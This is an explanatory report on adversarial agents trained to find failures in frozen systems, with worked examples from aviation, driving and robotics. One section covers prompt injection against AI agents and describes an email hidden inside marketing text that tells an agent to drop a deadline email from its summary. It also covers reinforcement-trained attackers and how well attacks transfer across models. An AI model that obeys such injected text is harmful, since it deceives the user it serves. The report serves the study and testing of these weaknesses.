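# Adversarial agents trained to find failures in fixed systems, and their use in testing deployed AI agents

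## Testing a fixed system with a trained adversary

Adversarial testing with a trained opponent is a method of finding failures in automated systems. Testers take a system that no longer changes, such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, a self-driving car's controller or a language model that handles someone's email, and run it in a simulated environment with a second program, the adversary. They train the adversary, by trial and error, to make the system fail. The fixed system is called the system under test. Driving researchers call it the ego agent and the adversary the ado agent. Security researchers tend to call the system the victim, target or defender, and the adversary the attacker or red-teamer.

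Testers must first define what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any violation of a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. One example requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will always obey such a rule, but the proof requires a mathematical model of the system's internals and often becomes unmanageable for large systems. Testers can instead treat the system as a black box, giving it inputs and observing its behavior without analyzing its internals. The simplest black-box test uses random inputs. This can be nearly useless against a mature system, because failures are rare and usually involve a chain of events,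 and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. A trained adversary searches the same possibilities, but uses what it learned from earlier attempts to guide the search toward failures.

### Reinforcement learning

The training method is reinforcement learning. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) includes a test case in which a cruise controller follows a lead car driven by the adversary. At each time step the adversary observes a *state*, here the gap between the cars and both their speeds, and picks an *action*, here one of three accelerations. The simulator then advances one step and returns the next state and a number, the *reward*. In the simplest arrangement the reward is 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. The adversary's *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. The policy starts more or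 less random, and over many runs the learning algorithm shifts it towards actions that tended to precede reward.

Reward often comes late: braking in the third second may cause the crash in the ninth. The algorithm therefore maximises the sum of all rewards in a run, each shrunk according to its delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps counts as about 0.37 at the start, so the adversary learns to cause crashes sooner rather than later. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action.

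The algorithm learns only from differences in reward. If no early run produces a failure, every run gets a reward of zero, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one action over another. This is called a cold start, and it is the usual reason training fails against a strong system.

### Why the opponent stands still

Two parties act in the test environment, so the next state depends on both of them. If both are learning, each faces a moving target, and a trick that worked yesterday may fail today because the other side has changed. Freezing the system under test removes this difficulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, who trained adversaries in contests between simulated robots, set out the argument formally. Write s for the state, a for the adversary's action, b for the action of the system under test, and T for the rule that produces the next state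 from all three. Since the system follows a fixed policy π, its action b always comes from π(s), and one can fold it into the rule:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s)

Because the system under test is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, like friction or the shape of the road. This turns the two-player game into a Markov decision process in which only the adversary chooses actions, so any standard algorithm for such processes applies.

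Folding π into the environment requires only black-box access to π, because reinforcement learning works from samples. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries unlimited access to the victim's actions but none to its weights or activations. They add that even an attacker who knew the game's physics perfectly would not know T′, because it depends on the unknown π, and so would still have to learn by trial and error.

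A frozen opponent is realistic because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining introduces no new faults. Beating a fixed system can also be easier than building it. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a compact network was enough for an adversary trained to exploit a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The program was frozen, so the adversary faced a stationary problem, whereas the program itself had been trained against a constantly changing copy of itself.

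### AI agents and prompt injection

The same scheme applies to language models. An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material (emails, web pages, files) and acts through tools, which are functions it can call to send a message, change a file or make a payment. Prompt injection is text placed in that material to make the agent follow someone other than its user or operator. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a public contest in such attacks, give an example in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a harmless-looking summary and misses the deadline.

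In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a small language model as the adversary. It receives the user's task and the attacker's goal, then writes a piece of text to inject. The frozen agent reads the text, and the adversary receives a reward of 1 if the agent then carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it does not. Each contest lasts one move, so discounting plays no part. The adversary can query the target model but cannot see its weights or the scores it assigns to possible next words. A description of what an adversary can see, change and query, and of what counts as success, is called a threat model.

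### Recorded moves and policies

Many black-box testing tools search for and store one sequence of inputs that ends in failure. That sequence is specific to the run in which it worked. Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a pursuit on a grid, where a sequence that traps the evader from one starting position fails from another, or against an evader that moves two cells at a time. A policy gives an action for every state, including states never reached in training, although the action may be a poor one in states far from any seen in training. For engineers, the difference is mostly in the work of retesting, because a search tool has to start again after each revision of the system, whereas testers can simply rerun a policy.

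"Transfer" can therefore mean two things. In attack transfer, a fixed attack found against one system also works against another. In adversary transfer, a trained adversary finds working attacks against a system or environment it was not trained on, without further training.

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in their contest and reran them, unchanged, against fifteen models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. Success depended heavily on which model an attack came from. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded at rates of 44% to 81% on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. These rates are high partly because the collection held only attacks that had already succeeded somewhere, and contestants were free to adapt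 a trick from one model to the next. Many attacks also failed when replayed on the model they came from, so a stored attack is not fully reliable even when nothing has changed.

Yin and colleagues tested whether a trained adversary transfers to new targets. The adversary was a small language model whose last training opponent was GPT-5.6-Terra, and they ran it, without retraining, against six models it had not encountered in training. Given ten attempts per test case, it broke between 21.8% and 95.4% of the cases, depending on the target. The same small model before training broke almost none. The adversary wrote new text for each case, but its instructions were the same for every target, so it was responding to the task and not to the particular target's behaviour. Yin and colleagues interpret the result as a transferable ability to attack. However, a stock of phrasings that happens to work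 on many models would produce similar figures, and the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

### Existence, success rate and frequency

People reporting test results regularly confuse three things: whether a failure exists at all, how often failures occur in ordinary use, and how often a given adversary causes one. A single counterexample shows that a failure exists. The failure rate in ordinary use is harder to establish because it requires a model of how likely each circumstance is. It is the share of runs that end in failure when the circumstances are drawn from that model. The adversary's success rate depends on the adversary as much as on the system.

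A trained adversary can find failures in far fewer episodes than random testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoid robots trained to stand upright. From random starting postures, the median robot of five fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Their adversary, which chose postures from the same range with the help of a predictor trained on earlier, clumsier versions of the robot, needed about 33 episodes to find a fall. Someone who ran 300,000 random episodes, roughly as many as the training took, would still have had about a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls, since (1 − 1/110,000)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.065.

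Importance sampling can use the failures an adversary finds to estimate how often a system would fail in ordinary use. It weights each failure by the probability of its circumstances in ordinary use divided by the probability with which the adversary picked them. If the adversary picks a posture a thousand times more often than it occurs in ordinary use, each fall from that posture counts as a thousandth of a fall. The method requires known probabilities and an adversary that has some chance of picking every circumstance that can lead to failure. Adversaries built only to find failures are often unsuitable because, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes, such searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored. For prompt injection, the probabilities are the bigger obstacle, because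 it is hard to see where anyone would get a trustworthy distribution of what strangers will write in emails next year.

Work on AI agents mostly reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@10 is the share of test cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, the adversary of Yin and colleagues reached an ASR of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0%. If every attempt had independently had an 18.3% chance of success, whatever the test case, ASR@10 would have been about 87%. It was lower because the successes were concentrated in some test cases, while all ten attempts failed in more than half. Dziemian and colleagues report an even sharper contrast for Claude Opus 4.5, against which 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. An attacker who can send the same agent many emails is therefore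 a greater risk than the 0.5% suggests.

Differences in attack budget also make success rates harder to compare. On one target model, *AutoPI* (2026) reports first-attempt success rates of 42.6% for an attacker trained beforehand by reinforcement learning and 10.4% for an untrained starting attack. It also notes that a hundred attempts by one method can cost less than ten by another. Measured success rates can be above zero even without an attack. In one of the code-review tests in *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark with long documents, the model did what the attacker wanted in 10% of cases with no injected text.

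### What a success rate can prove

Game theorists call a fixed policy's performance against the worst possible opponent its exploitability. Computing this exactly requires working through the entire game tree, which is infeasible for large games, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, train an opponent and use its score instead. Let J(α) be the success rate of adversary α against the frozen system. Worst-case vulnerability is the largest J(α) over all adversaries that the threat model allows. A trained adversary is one of these, so its score is a lower bound on that maximum, aside from sampling error. Finding a stronger adversary tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes computing three opponents by different methods and keeping the best score, and still calls the result a lower bound.

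A high success rate is therefore much more informative than a low one. On GPT-5.6-Terra, two established training methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, produced adversaries with an ASR@10 of exactly 0%. The adversary that reached 45.0% used PISmith's own learning algorithm, but Yin and colleagues had first trained it on easier targets, which got it past the cold start. A tester who stopped after the two zeros would have found no failures in a vulnerable model. Replaying old failures can mislead in the same way. Uesato and colleagues restarted their robots from the postures that had caused falls during training. One robot didn't fall from any of them, although it could still fall from others. More testing raises confidence, but Corso and colleagues warn that proving the absence of failures by black-box sampling may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples.

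Contestants saw the full conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their contest results an upper bound. That is a reasonable judgement about the contest's conditions, but it is not a bound in the mathematical sense. Under the contest's own rules, the success rates are a lower bound on the worst case, because a better contestant might have succeeded more often.

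All of this depends on what the threat model allows. Suppose the adversary in the cruise-control test may drive the lead car in any way and is rewarded for any collision. It can then reverse into the car behind, and its success rate may approach 100% without the engineers learning anything about their controller. Qin and colleagues had the same problem in a lane-change test, where the adversary could always force a sideways crash until they required it to be ahead of the other car before merging. Better software would not help much, because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity like driving, as Gleave and colleagues note. The remedy is a constraint on the adversary's behaviour that keeps its tests reasonable. If the lead car has to keep moving forward and stay under the speed limit, a collision is again evidence about the controller of the car behind.

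## Aircraft and traffic simulators: adversaries held to likely behaviour

A rule such as "keep moving forward" excludes one kind of unreasonable behaviour but allows any other. Researchers who test aircraft and car software have often used a graded limit instead. They start from a probability model of how often pilots turn, pedestrians speed up or sensors misread, and they penalise the adversary for each improbable event it relies on. One such method is adaptive stress testing (AST). Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many settings an adversary can almost always reach a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane of the car under test at the last moment, and no controller could prevent the crash. AST therefore looks for the most likely failure.

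### How the reward works

In AST the adversary controls the *disturbances*, meaning whatever is random in the simulator: wind, sensor errors, the movements of pilots, drivers and pedestrians. At every step it observes the state s and picks a disturbance x. The simulator applies x, computes the response of the system under test, and returns p(x | s), the probability that the model gives to x in that state. The run ends at a failure or after a set number of steps. The reward is:

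- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- R_E at the end, if the run ended in a failure
- −d at the end, if it did not

R_E is a fixed bonus. The miss distance d measures how close the run came to a failure, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and rarer disturbances reduce the adversary's reward more.

The reward uses the logarithm of each step's probability because reinforcement learning adds rewards, whereas the probability of a whole path is the product of its steps' probabilities. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of that product, which increases with the product, so among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. This works only if late steps count as much as early ones, so Lee and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1.

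In an invented example with three steps, a pedestrian at each step keeps a steady pace with probability 0.9, speeds up slightly with probability 0.05, leaps forward with probability 0.0001, or moves in some other way. The car under test hits the pedestrian on two paths and misses by two metres on a third.

| Path | Probability | Sum of logs | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
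| Steady, speeds up, speeds up: collision | 0.00225 | −6.10 | −6.10 | 93.90 |
| Steady, steady, leaps: collision | 0.000081 | −9.42 | −9.42 | 90.58 |
| Steady throughout: no collision | 0.729 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −2.32 |

The collision with the two small accelerations is about 28 times as likely as the one with the leap, and it scores higher under either bonus. With no bonus, the harmless walk scores higher than both collisions, and the adversary would learn to do nothing. The gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any safe run. The miss distance also helps with the cold start, because a safe run scores higher the closer it came to a failure.

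Most real disturbances, such as accelerations, are continuous. For these, p is a probability density, which can be used to rank one path against another but does not give the probability of an accident.

### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace the older TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and instruct pilots to climb, descend or hold. They searched for near mid-air collisions, defined as breaches of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier.

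The FAA supplied the prototype as compiled software with a hidden memory, so the adversary could not observe the full state. The testers therefore had the adversary choose seeds, which are numbers that fix the output of a random-number generator. The simulator used each seed to draw a disturbance from its own probability model, then returned the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure had occurred. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying them. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of seed sequences. It most often revisits branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and completes each run with randomly chosen seeds.

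This form of AST produces one recorded sequence of seeds for each starting position, not a policy.

In the two-aircraft tests, the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary behaviour came from a statistical model built on radar data from across the US airspace. The adversary decided how the pilots flew whenever no instruction was active. The pilots obeyed every instruction exactly, after a delay of five seconds for a first instruction and three for a later one. The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions, and from 25 of 100 in a three-aircraft version that took its positions from a simpler model. Random simulation of two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time as the search, found none.

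These percentages are not accident rates, because the testers chose starting positions likely to end in a near collision and then searched for one. The other starting positions are not shown to be safe, because the search may have missed a near collision there.

The recorded runs were useful mainly for explaining how failures happened. In one, an aircraft received an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude in the seconds before the pilot reacted. The pilot then climbed from below into the other's path. In some three-aircraft runs, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two. Normally one aircraft with conflicting messages stays level and the others go around it, but here all three had them, and none gained vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the teams behind both systems were working on it.

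A second experiment compared the new system, ACAS X, with the old one, TCAS. The adversary fed the same seeds to two simulators, one for each system. It earned the bonus when ACAS X failed and lost the same amount when TCAS failed, so it looked for encounters that only TCAS handled. Testers could use this method to find faults that a revision introduced into a system. The search kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, from 10 starting positions, only ACAS X had a near collision. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 paths, from 22 starting positions, in which only TCAS had one. The direction of this difference agrees with ordinary simulation, in which ACAS X lowered the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The path counts can't provide such a percentage because they come from a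 search for failures.

Some of the ACAS X failures came from a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend steeply. Alerting earlier would prevent some of these failures but bring back the unnecessary alerts. Designers can choose between the two only if they know how often steep encounters happen, so the likelihood of a failure matters as much as its existence.

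### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving. A simulated car approaches a crossing at about 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians start to cross. At every step, the adversary sets two accelerations for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. It can therefore cause a crash through pedestrian movement, faulty sensing or both.

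Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to act as the adversary's policy. The network observed the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. Both methods found collisions, but the network found more likely ones with fewer calls to the simulator. The car's rules ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it could fail to react in time to a pedestrian moving quickly from the kerb. The researchers say that their driving model is unsafe and that they meant to demonstrate the testing method. The experiment shows that AST can exploit a known weakness, but not that it can find an unknown one in mature software.

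Their reward differs from the one above. The agent receives 0 for a collision. If a run ends without one, the agent loses 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian. At every other step it loses log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the chosen disturbance is from the average one, relative to the normal spread of disturbances.

M is only a loose proxy for probability. The pedestrian model is Gaussian (bell-shaped), so the log-probability of a step falls by M²/2, while the penalty log(1 + M) rises ever more slowly as M grows. For example, a pedestrian might depart from the average by one unit at each of ten steps, or make a single jolt of nine units and stay at the average for the other nine steps. The total penalty is 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.9 for the steady walk and log 10 ≈ 2.3 for the jolt, so the adversary would choose the jolt. Yet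 the jolt is far less likely under the Gaussian model, because it lowers the log-probability by 40.5, compared with 5 for the steady walk. Koren and colleagues judged the finished collisions by their likelihood, which offers some protection, but training can still favour sudden movements that are almost impossible under the pedestrian model.

Even a correct likelihood does not show who was to blame for a crash. A later study of the same crossing, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), adds rules about traffic responsibility to the reward.

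### Reusing what earlier versions taught

A search that starts afresh for each new version of a system uses nothing learned from testing the previous ones. Uesato and colleagues made an early attempt to keep that knowledge with their adversary for a humanoid robot.

The finished robot fell too rarely for a learning algorithm to learn much from its falls, but it had fallen often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues used the records of that training to train a network that predicts f(x, θ), the probability that the version of the robot described by θ fails from starting condition x. In the simplest case, θ is just the stage of training. To test the finished robot, the adversary draws a batch of starting postures from the ordinary distribution and runs the robot from the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, repeating this until the robot falls. Because every posture comes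 from the ordinary distribution, the adversary cannot choose an impossible one.

A simplified case shows why old failures can help. Suppose f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ), where g is how difficult the posture is and h is how clumsy that version of the robot is. Later versions have a smaller h, but the postures keep the same order of difficulty. The adversary needs only that order, so it can learn g from clumsy versions that fell often and apply it to a robot that rarely falls.

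Finding failures became much faster in both test domains. In a car-racing simulator, where the adversary chose the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5. For the humanoid, the expected time to find one fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speed-up was about 61-fold.

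This depends on old and new versions failing in related ways. If a redesign removes the old weaknesses and introduces a different one, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong postures. The tests covered successive stages of a single training process, where related failures are about as likely as they can be.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) test the premise under harder conditions in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*. Their adversaries choose a disturbance at every step, and some of the systems they test differ in design as well as in skill. They carry a set of action values from one test to the next. The action value Q(s, x) is the total discounted reward that the adversary can expect after choosing disturbance x in state s. They try three ways of reusing these values.

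Fine-tuning keeps the previous adversary's network and retrains only its last layer. A method called A2T ("attend, adapt and transfer") keeps all k earlier networks and trains a new one beside them:

Q(s) = w₀(s) · Q_new(s) + w₁(s) · Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s) · Q_k(s)

The weights add up to 1 and depend on the state, so an old adversary can contribute where its experience applies and not elsewhere. The third method, their own, adds a learned linear transformation before and after each old network. Their example is a maze that mirrors an earlier one. The old moves are all wrong in the new maze, but reflecting both the map and the directions makes them right again.

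The experiments used two simple worlds. In the grid world, the adversary tries to collide with an agent before the agent reaches a goal. In the driving world, the adversary controls a pedestrian crossing in front of a car with a blind spot.

| World | Difference between systems | Effect on training steps, compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Ten snapshots of one agent as it improves | A2T saved up to half on some versions |
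| Grid | Different walls and goals, agents equally competent | A2T took longer; with transformations, savings of up to half |
| Driving | Blind spot shrinks from 30° to 6° over ten versions | A2T saved more than tenfold in some cases |
| Driving | Nine cars with blind spots of different direction and width | Transformations beat plain A2T on many of the cars |

Corso and Kochenderfer made the test in the last row deliberately hard by picking the nine cars from a pool of thirty so that an adversary trained for one would do badly against another.

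They also measured performance before any new training, which is the closest measure to what this report calls adversary transfer. Reused adversaries started well ahead in all four series, but they were compared only with an untrained network, which is a low bar. Their head start shrank as the improving systems progressed, probably because later versions were harder to defeat. It was smallest between the differently built grid worlds.

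Fine-tuning needed the least computation but performed disappointingly. In three of the four series, it never matched an adversary trained from scratch for the same number of steps. This may be largely because only the last layer was retrained. Features learned against one system may not suit the next, and a single layer has limited room to compensate. The experiment does not show how well retraining the whole network would work. The savings in the table also exclude the computation used to train the earlier adversaries. That is fair if testers had to train them anyway, but a team testing its first version saves nothing.

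### From failures to a crash rate

A regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road needs its crash rate, and knowing the most likely crash is not enough to calculate it. Importance sampling, the reweighting method introduced earlier, can estimate the rate.

Suppose that in ordinary traffic a neighbouring car cuts in sharply on 1 run in 10,000. The car under test crashes in 2% of sharp cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 in a million, and random testing would produce one crash per 500,000 runs on average. Now let an adversary cause the cut-in on half of all runs. In 1,000 runs there are about 500 cut-ins and 10 crashes. The weight of each crash is the natural probability of the cut-in divided by the adversary's:

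0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, again 2 in a million, from 1,000 runs.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose starting conditions, sampling each in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted failure probability. They prove that this gives the estimate that varies least when the prediction is correct. For example, it multiplies the natural probability of a posture with a 4% chance of a fall by twice the factor used for one with a 1% chance. To land within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Estimating the rate takes far more episodes than finding a single fall because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

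The same calculation is much harder in traffic, where many vehicles make a decision every fraction of a second. The weight of a run becomes a product with a factor for every decision:

W = [p(u₀ | s₀) / q(u₀ | s₀)] × [p(u₁ | s₁) / q(u₁ | s₁)] × …

Here u is what the surrounding vehicles do at each moment, p is its probability in natural traffic, and q is its probability under the adversary. If the adversary interferes constantly, these products vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, keep interference rare. The surrounding vehicles follow patterns learned from large sets of recorded driving, and whenever they do, the factor is exactly 1. The adversary acts only on the vehicle that poses the greatest danger at that moment, and sets the probability that this vehicle makes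 a hostile move.

The adversary's reward is also unusual, because a run without a crash earns 0 and a crash earns a penalty that grows with the crash's weight. The penalty works this way because a single rare crash with a large weight can change the estimate a lot, whereas frequent crashes with small weights keep it stable. Training lowers the penalty by making the natural routes to a crash more common in the test. The choice of training data also matters. When Feng and colleagues trained on runs generated by the adversary's current policy, the number of crashes rose as hoped, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The error went away when they switched to data from a separate, fixed policy.

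The method is called "dense" because it deletes uneventful driving and joins up the critical moments that remain. In most states, no crash is possible within the next second or so, whatever the other vehicles do, and these states add only noise to what the adversary learns. In a simpler task, where the adversary only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from scratch, made no progress on that task, while the dense version learned it.

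In 400-metre runs on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs with natural traffic and about once in 312 with the adversary. Each adversarial crash therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a natural one. Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million natural runs, about 2,100 times as many as the 91,000 adversarial runs needed. The natural figure corresponds to roughly 30 crashes, which is what that precision requires. In an unusually direct check, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million natural runs, and the reweighted adversarial results agreed with them on the overall crash rate and the mix of crash types.

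They then put a second model of self-driving car into the same traffic without retraining the adversary. The estimate was again accurate and took about a thousand times less testing. This kind of adversary transfer has an advantage over cases where the adversary only has to find a failure. A poor match with the new car makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided that the adversary leaves every dangerous move some probability.

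Finally, they tested a real car running the open-source Autoware driving system on two test tracks, adding simulated vehicles to what the system perceived. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required over 20 million runs on each track, so the estimates can't be checked directly.

### When the probability model is wrong

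Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning it has the same expected value as testing in their model of natural traffic. The 30% margin likewise covers only random sampling error. If the model misrepresents real traffic, the estimate will converge on the wrong value as test runs are added.

In the cut-in example, suppose drivers actually cut in on 1 run in 1,000, ten times as often as the model assumes. Each crash should then have a weight of 0.002, and the true crash rate is 20 in a million. The test's estimate is still 2 in a million, and its results show no sign of the error. Errors also multiply along a chain of events. If a crash requires three separate manoeuvres and the model gives each one half its true probability, the estimate for that crash is too low by a factor of eight.

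Errors in the probability model do less harm to a search for the most likely failure. A crash that AST finds in the simulator is still a crash of the software under test, whatever its probability, but the failures may be ranked wrongly. Lee and colleagues report near collisions in which two aircraft fly level, safely apart, until one suddenly dives or climbs towards the other as they pass. They judge these encounters even rarer than their model suggests, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator leaves out. Developers who trusted the ranking might tune the system to prevent encounters that hardly ever happen, and accept more false alarms as a result.

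The pedestrian model of Koren and colleagues has a similar gap. On average, its pedestrians hold their course regardless of where the car is, whereas people at a real crossing look at approaching cars. The researchers also chose the spread of the pedestrians' movements by hand. In a related study, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the best-scoring failure for one choice of probabilities has the pedestrian step into the street and hit the car just as it passes the crossing. Whether that is a likely accident or an artefact of the model depends on the probabilities chosen.

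Events that the model leaves out are a worse problem than events to which it assigns the wrong probability. In the ACAS X tests, the simulated pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay and the sensors had no noise, so no adversary could find a failure that begins with a pilot ignoring an instruction or a sensor misreading an altitude. Feng's traffic simulation varies the vehicles and the road layout but not the weather, so its crash rate applies only to the conditions it simulates.

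The assumption that the model is trustworthy is strongest where testers define the environment themselves, as with the robot's starting postures, and reasonable for common manoeuvres in radar or traffic recordings. It is weakest for the rare behaviour these adversaries look for, because there is little data to fit. If better data on cut-ins arrives, testers who kept full records can partly correct their results by recomputing the weights of old runs without repeating them, as long as the adversary tried the relevant manoeuvres often enough. The most likely failure is harder to correct, because the search may never have visited the failure that is most likely under the new probabilities.

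## Road users constrained by temporal logic

Testers who lack reliable figures for how often drivers cut in or brake hard can still write rules for what a reasonable driver does, such as keep moving forward, stay under the speed limit and stop at red lights. Qin and colleagues constrain their adversaries with such rules. They write both the rules and the specification of the system under test in signal temporal logic, a formal language, and derive the adversary's reward from the formulas. In adaptive stress testing, engineers instead design the reward by hand and penalize the adversary for improbable moves. Rules require no traffic data, but they don't distinguish more reasonable behavior from less reasonable behavior among the actions they permit.

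### A pursuit on a grid

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how quantities change during a run. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as "the gap is greater than 5 metres". "And", "or" and "not" combine these statements, and two operators place them in time. G_[0,k] φ ("always") means the statement φ holds at every moment from 0 to k. F_[0,k] φ ("eventually") means φ holds at some moment in that period.

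Qin and colleagues introduce their method with a game on a square grid. The system under test is an evader with a fixed, handwritten rule. It moves in whichever direction takes it furthest from its pursuer, and if a wall is in the way it takes a set alternative. The pursuer is the adversary. The distance between them is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from one to the other, and the evader's specification is:

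G_[0,k] (distance > r)

The pursuer must satisfy G_[0,k] (speed ≤ 1), which limits it to one cell per time step along either axis. Without this constraint, it could jump to any cell and win at once, and the testers would learn nothing.

STL assigns each run a number, the margin, that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates a formula. Most of the literature calls this number robustness. A positive margin means that the run satisfies the formula. At a single moment, the margin of "distance > r" is the distance minus r. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the period, because one breach is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

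If r is 2 and the distances over four steps are 6, 4, 3 and 1, the margins are 4, 2, 1 and −1. The evader's specification then has a margin of −1, and its negation, the pursuer's goal, has a margin of +1. A pursuer that came no closer than 3 cells would score −1, and one that came no closer than 5 would score −3. The learning algorithm can therefore rank failed attempts, which helps against a cold start.

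Margins depend on units. At a gap of 8 metres and a speed of 28 metres per second, the statement "gap > 5 and speed < 30" has margins of 3 and 2, so speed determines the result because it has the smaller margin. With speed in kilometres per hour, the second margin becomes 7.2, and the gap determines the result. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing each margin by a typical size for its quantity.

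### The search for a policy

The testers start with a specification ψ for the system, a set of constraints φ for each adversary, and a simulator. They look for adversary policies under which every adversary satisfies its constraints while the system violates ψ. If Π(φ) is the set of policies that always keep the constraints and Π(¬ψ) the set that always make the system fail, the policy they want lies in both:

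π ∈ Π(φ) ∩ Π(¬ψ)

The overlap may be empty, in which case no single permitted policy beats the system every time. Reactive synthesis can construct a policy that provably meets a formula. For STL, this mostly requires solving large optimisation problems with whole-number variables, which Qin and colleagues expect to scale badly with several agents. They use reinforcement learning instead, which doesn't prove that the policy meets the formula. They treat several adversaries as one whose action is the list of all their moves.

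*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already combined reinforcement learning with STL. Its algorithm trains an agent to make the system violate a formula and returns the first input signal that does so. That signal is a recorded sequence of moves, whereas Qin and colleagues keep the trained policy.

### A reward with ranked rules

The reward has to make the adversary both law-abiding and dangerous. Qin and colleagues ask the tester to rank the constraints by importance. The adversary receives nothing until the last step of the run, T. Let B be the largest size a margin can have, with anything beyond it cut off at B or −B. The final reward is then:

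- the margin of ¬ψ, if every constraint has a positive margin
- −M × B otherwise, where M counts the most important broken constraint and all the constraints ranked below it

The published formula has a sign problem. Its penalty is −M × ρ_min, where ρ_min is the smallest possible margin. The original paper defines ρ_min as positive, but the lower end of a range centred on zero must be negative. A later version of the work, *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), correctly makes ρ_min negative but leaves the penalty unchanged, which turns it into a bonus for breaking rules. Writing the penalty with a positive B removes the contradiction and makes the intended argument valid.

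An invented example has B = 10 and three rules, ranked in this order: do not reverse, do not run a red light, do not speed.

| What the adversary does | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every rule; the system fails by 2 | – | 2 |
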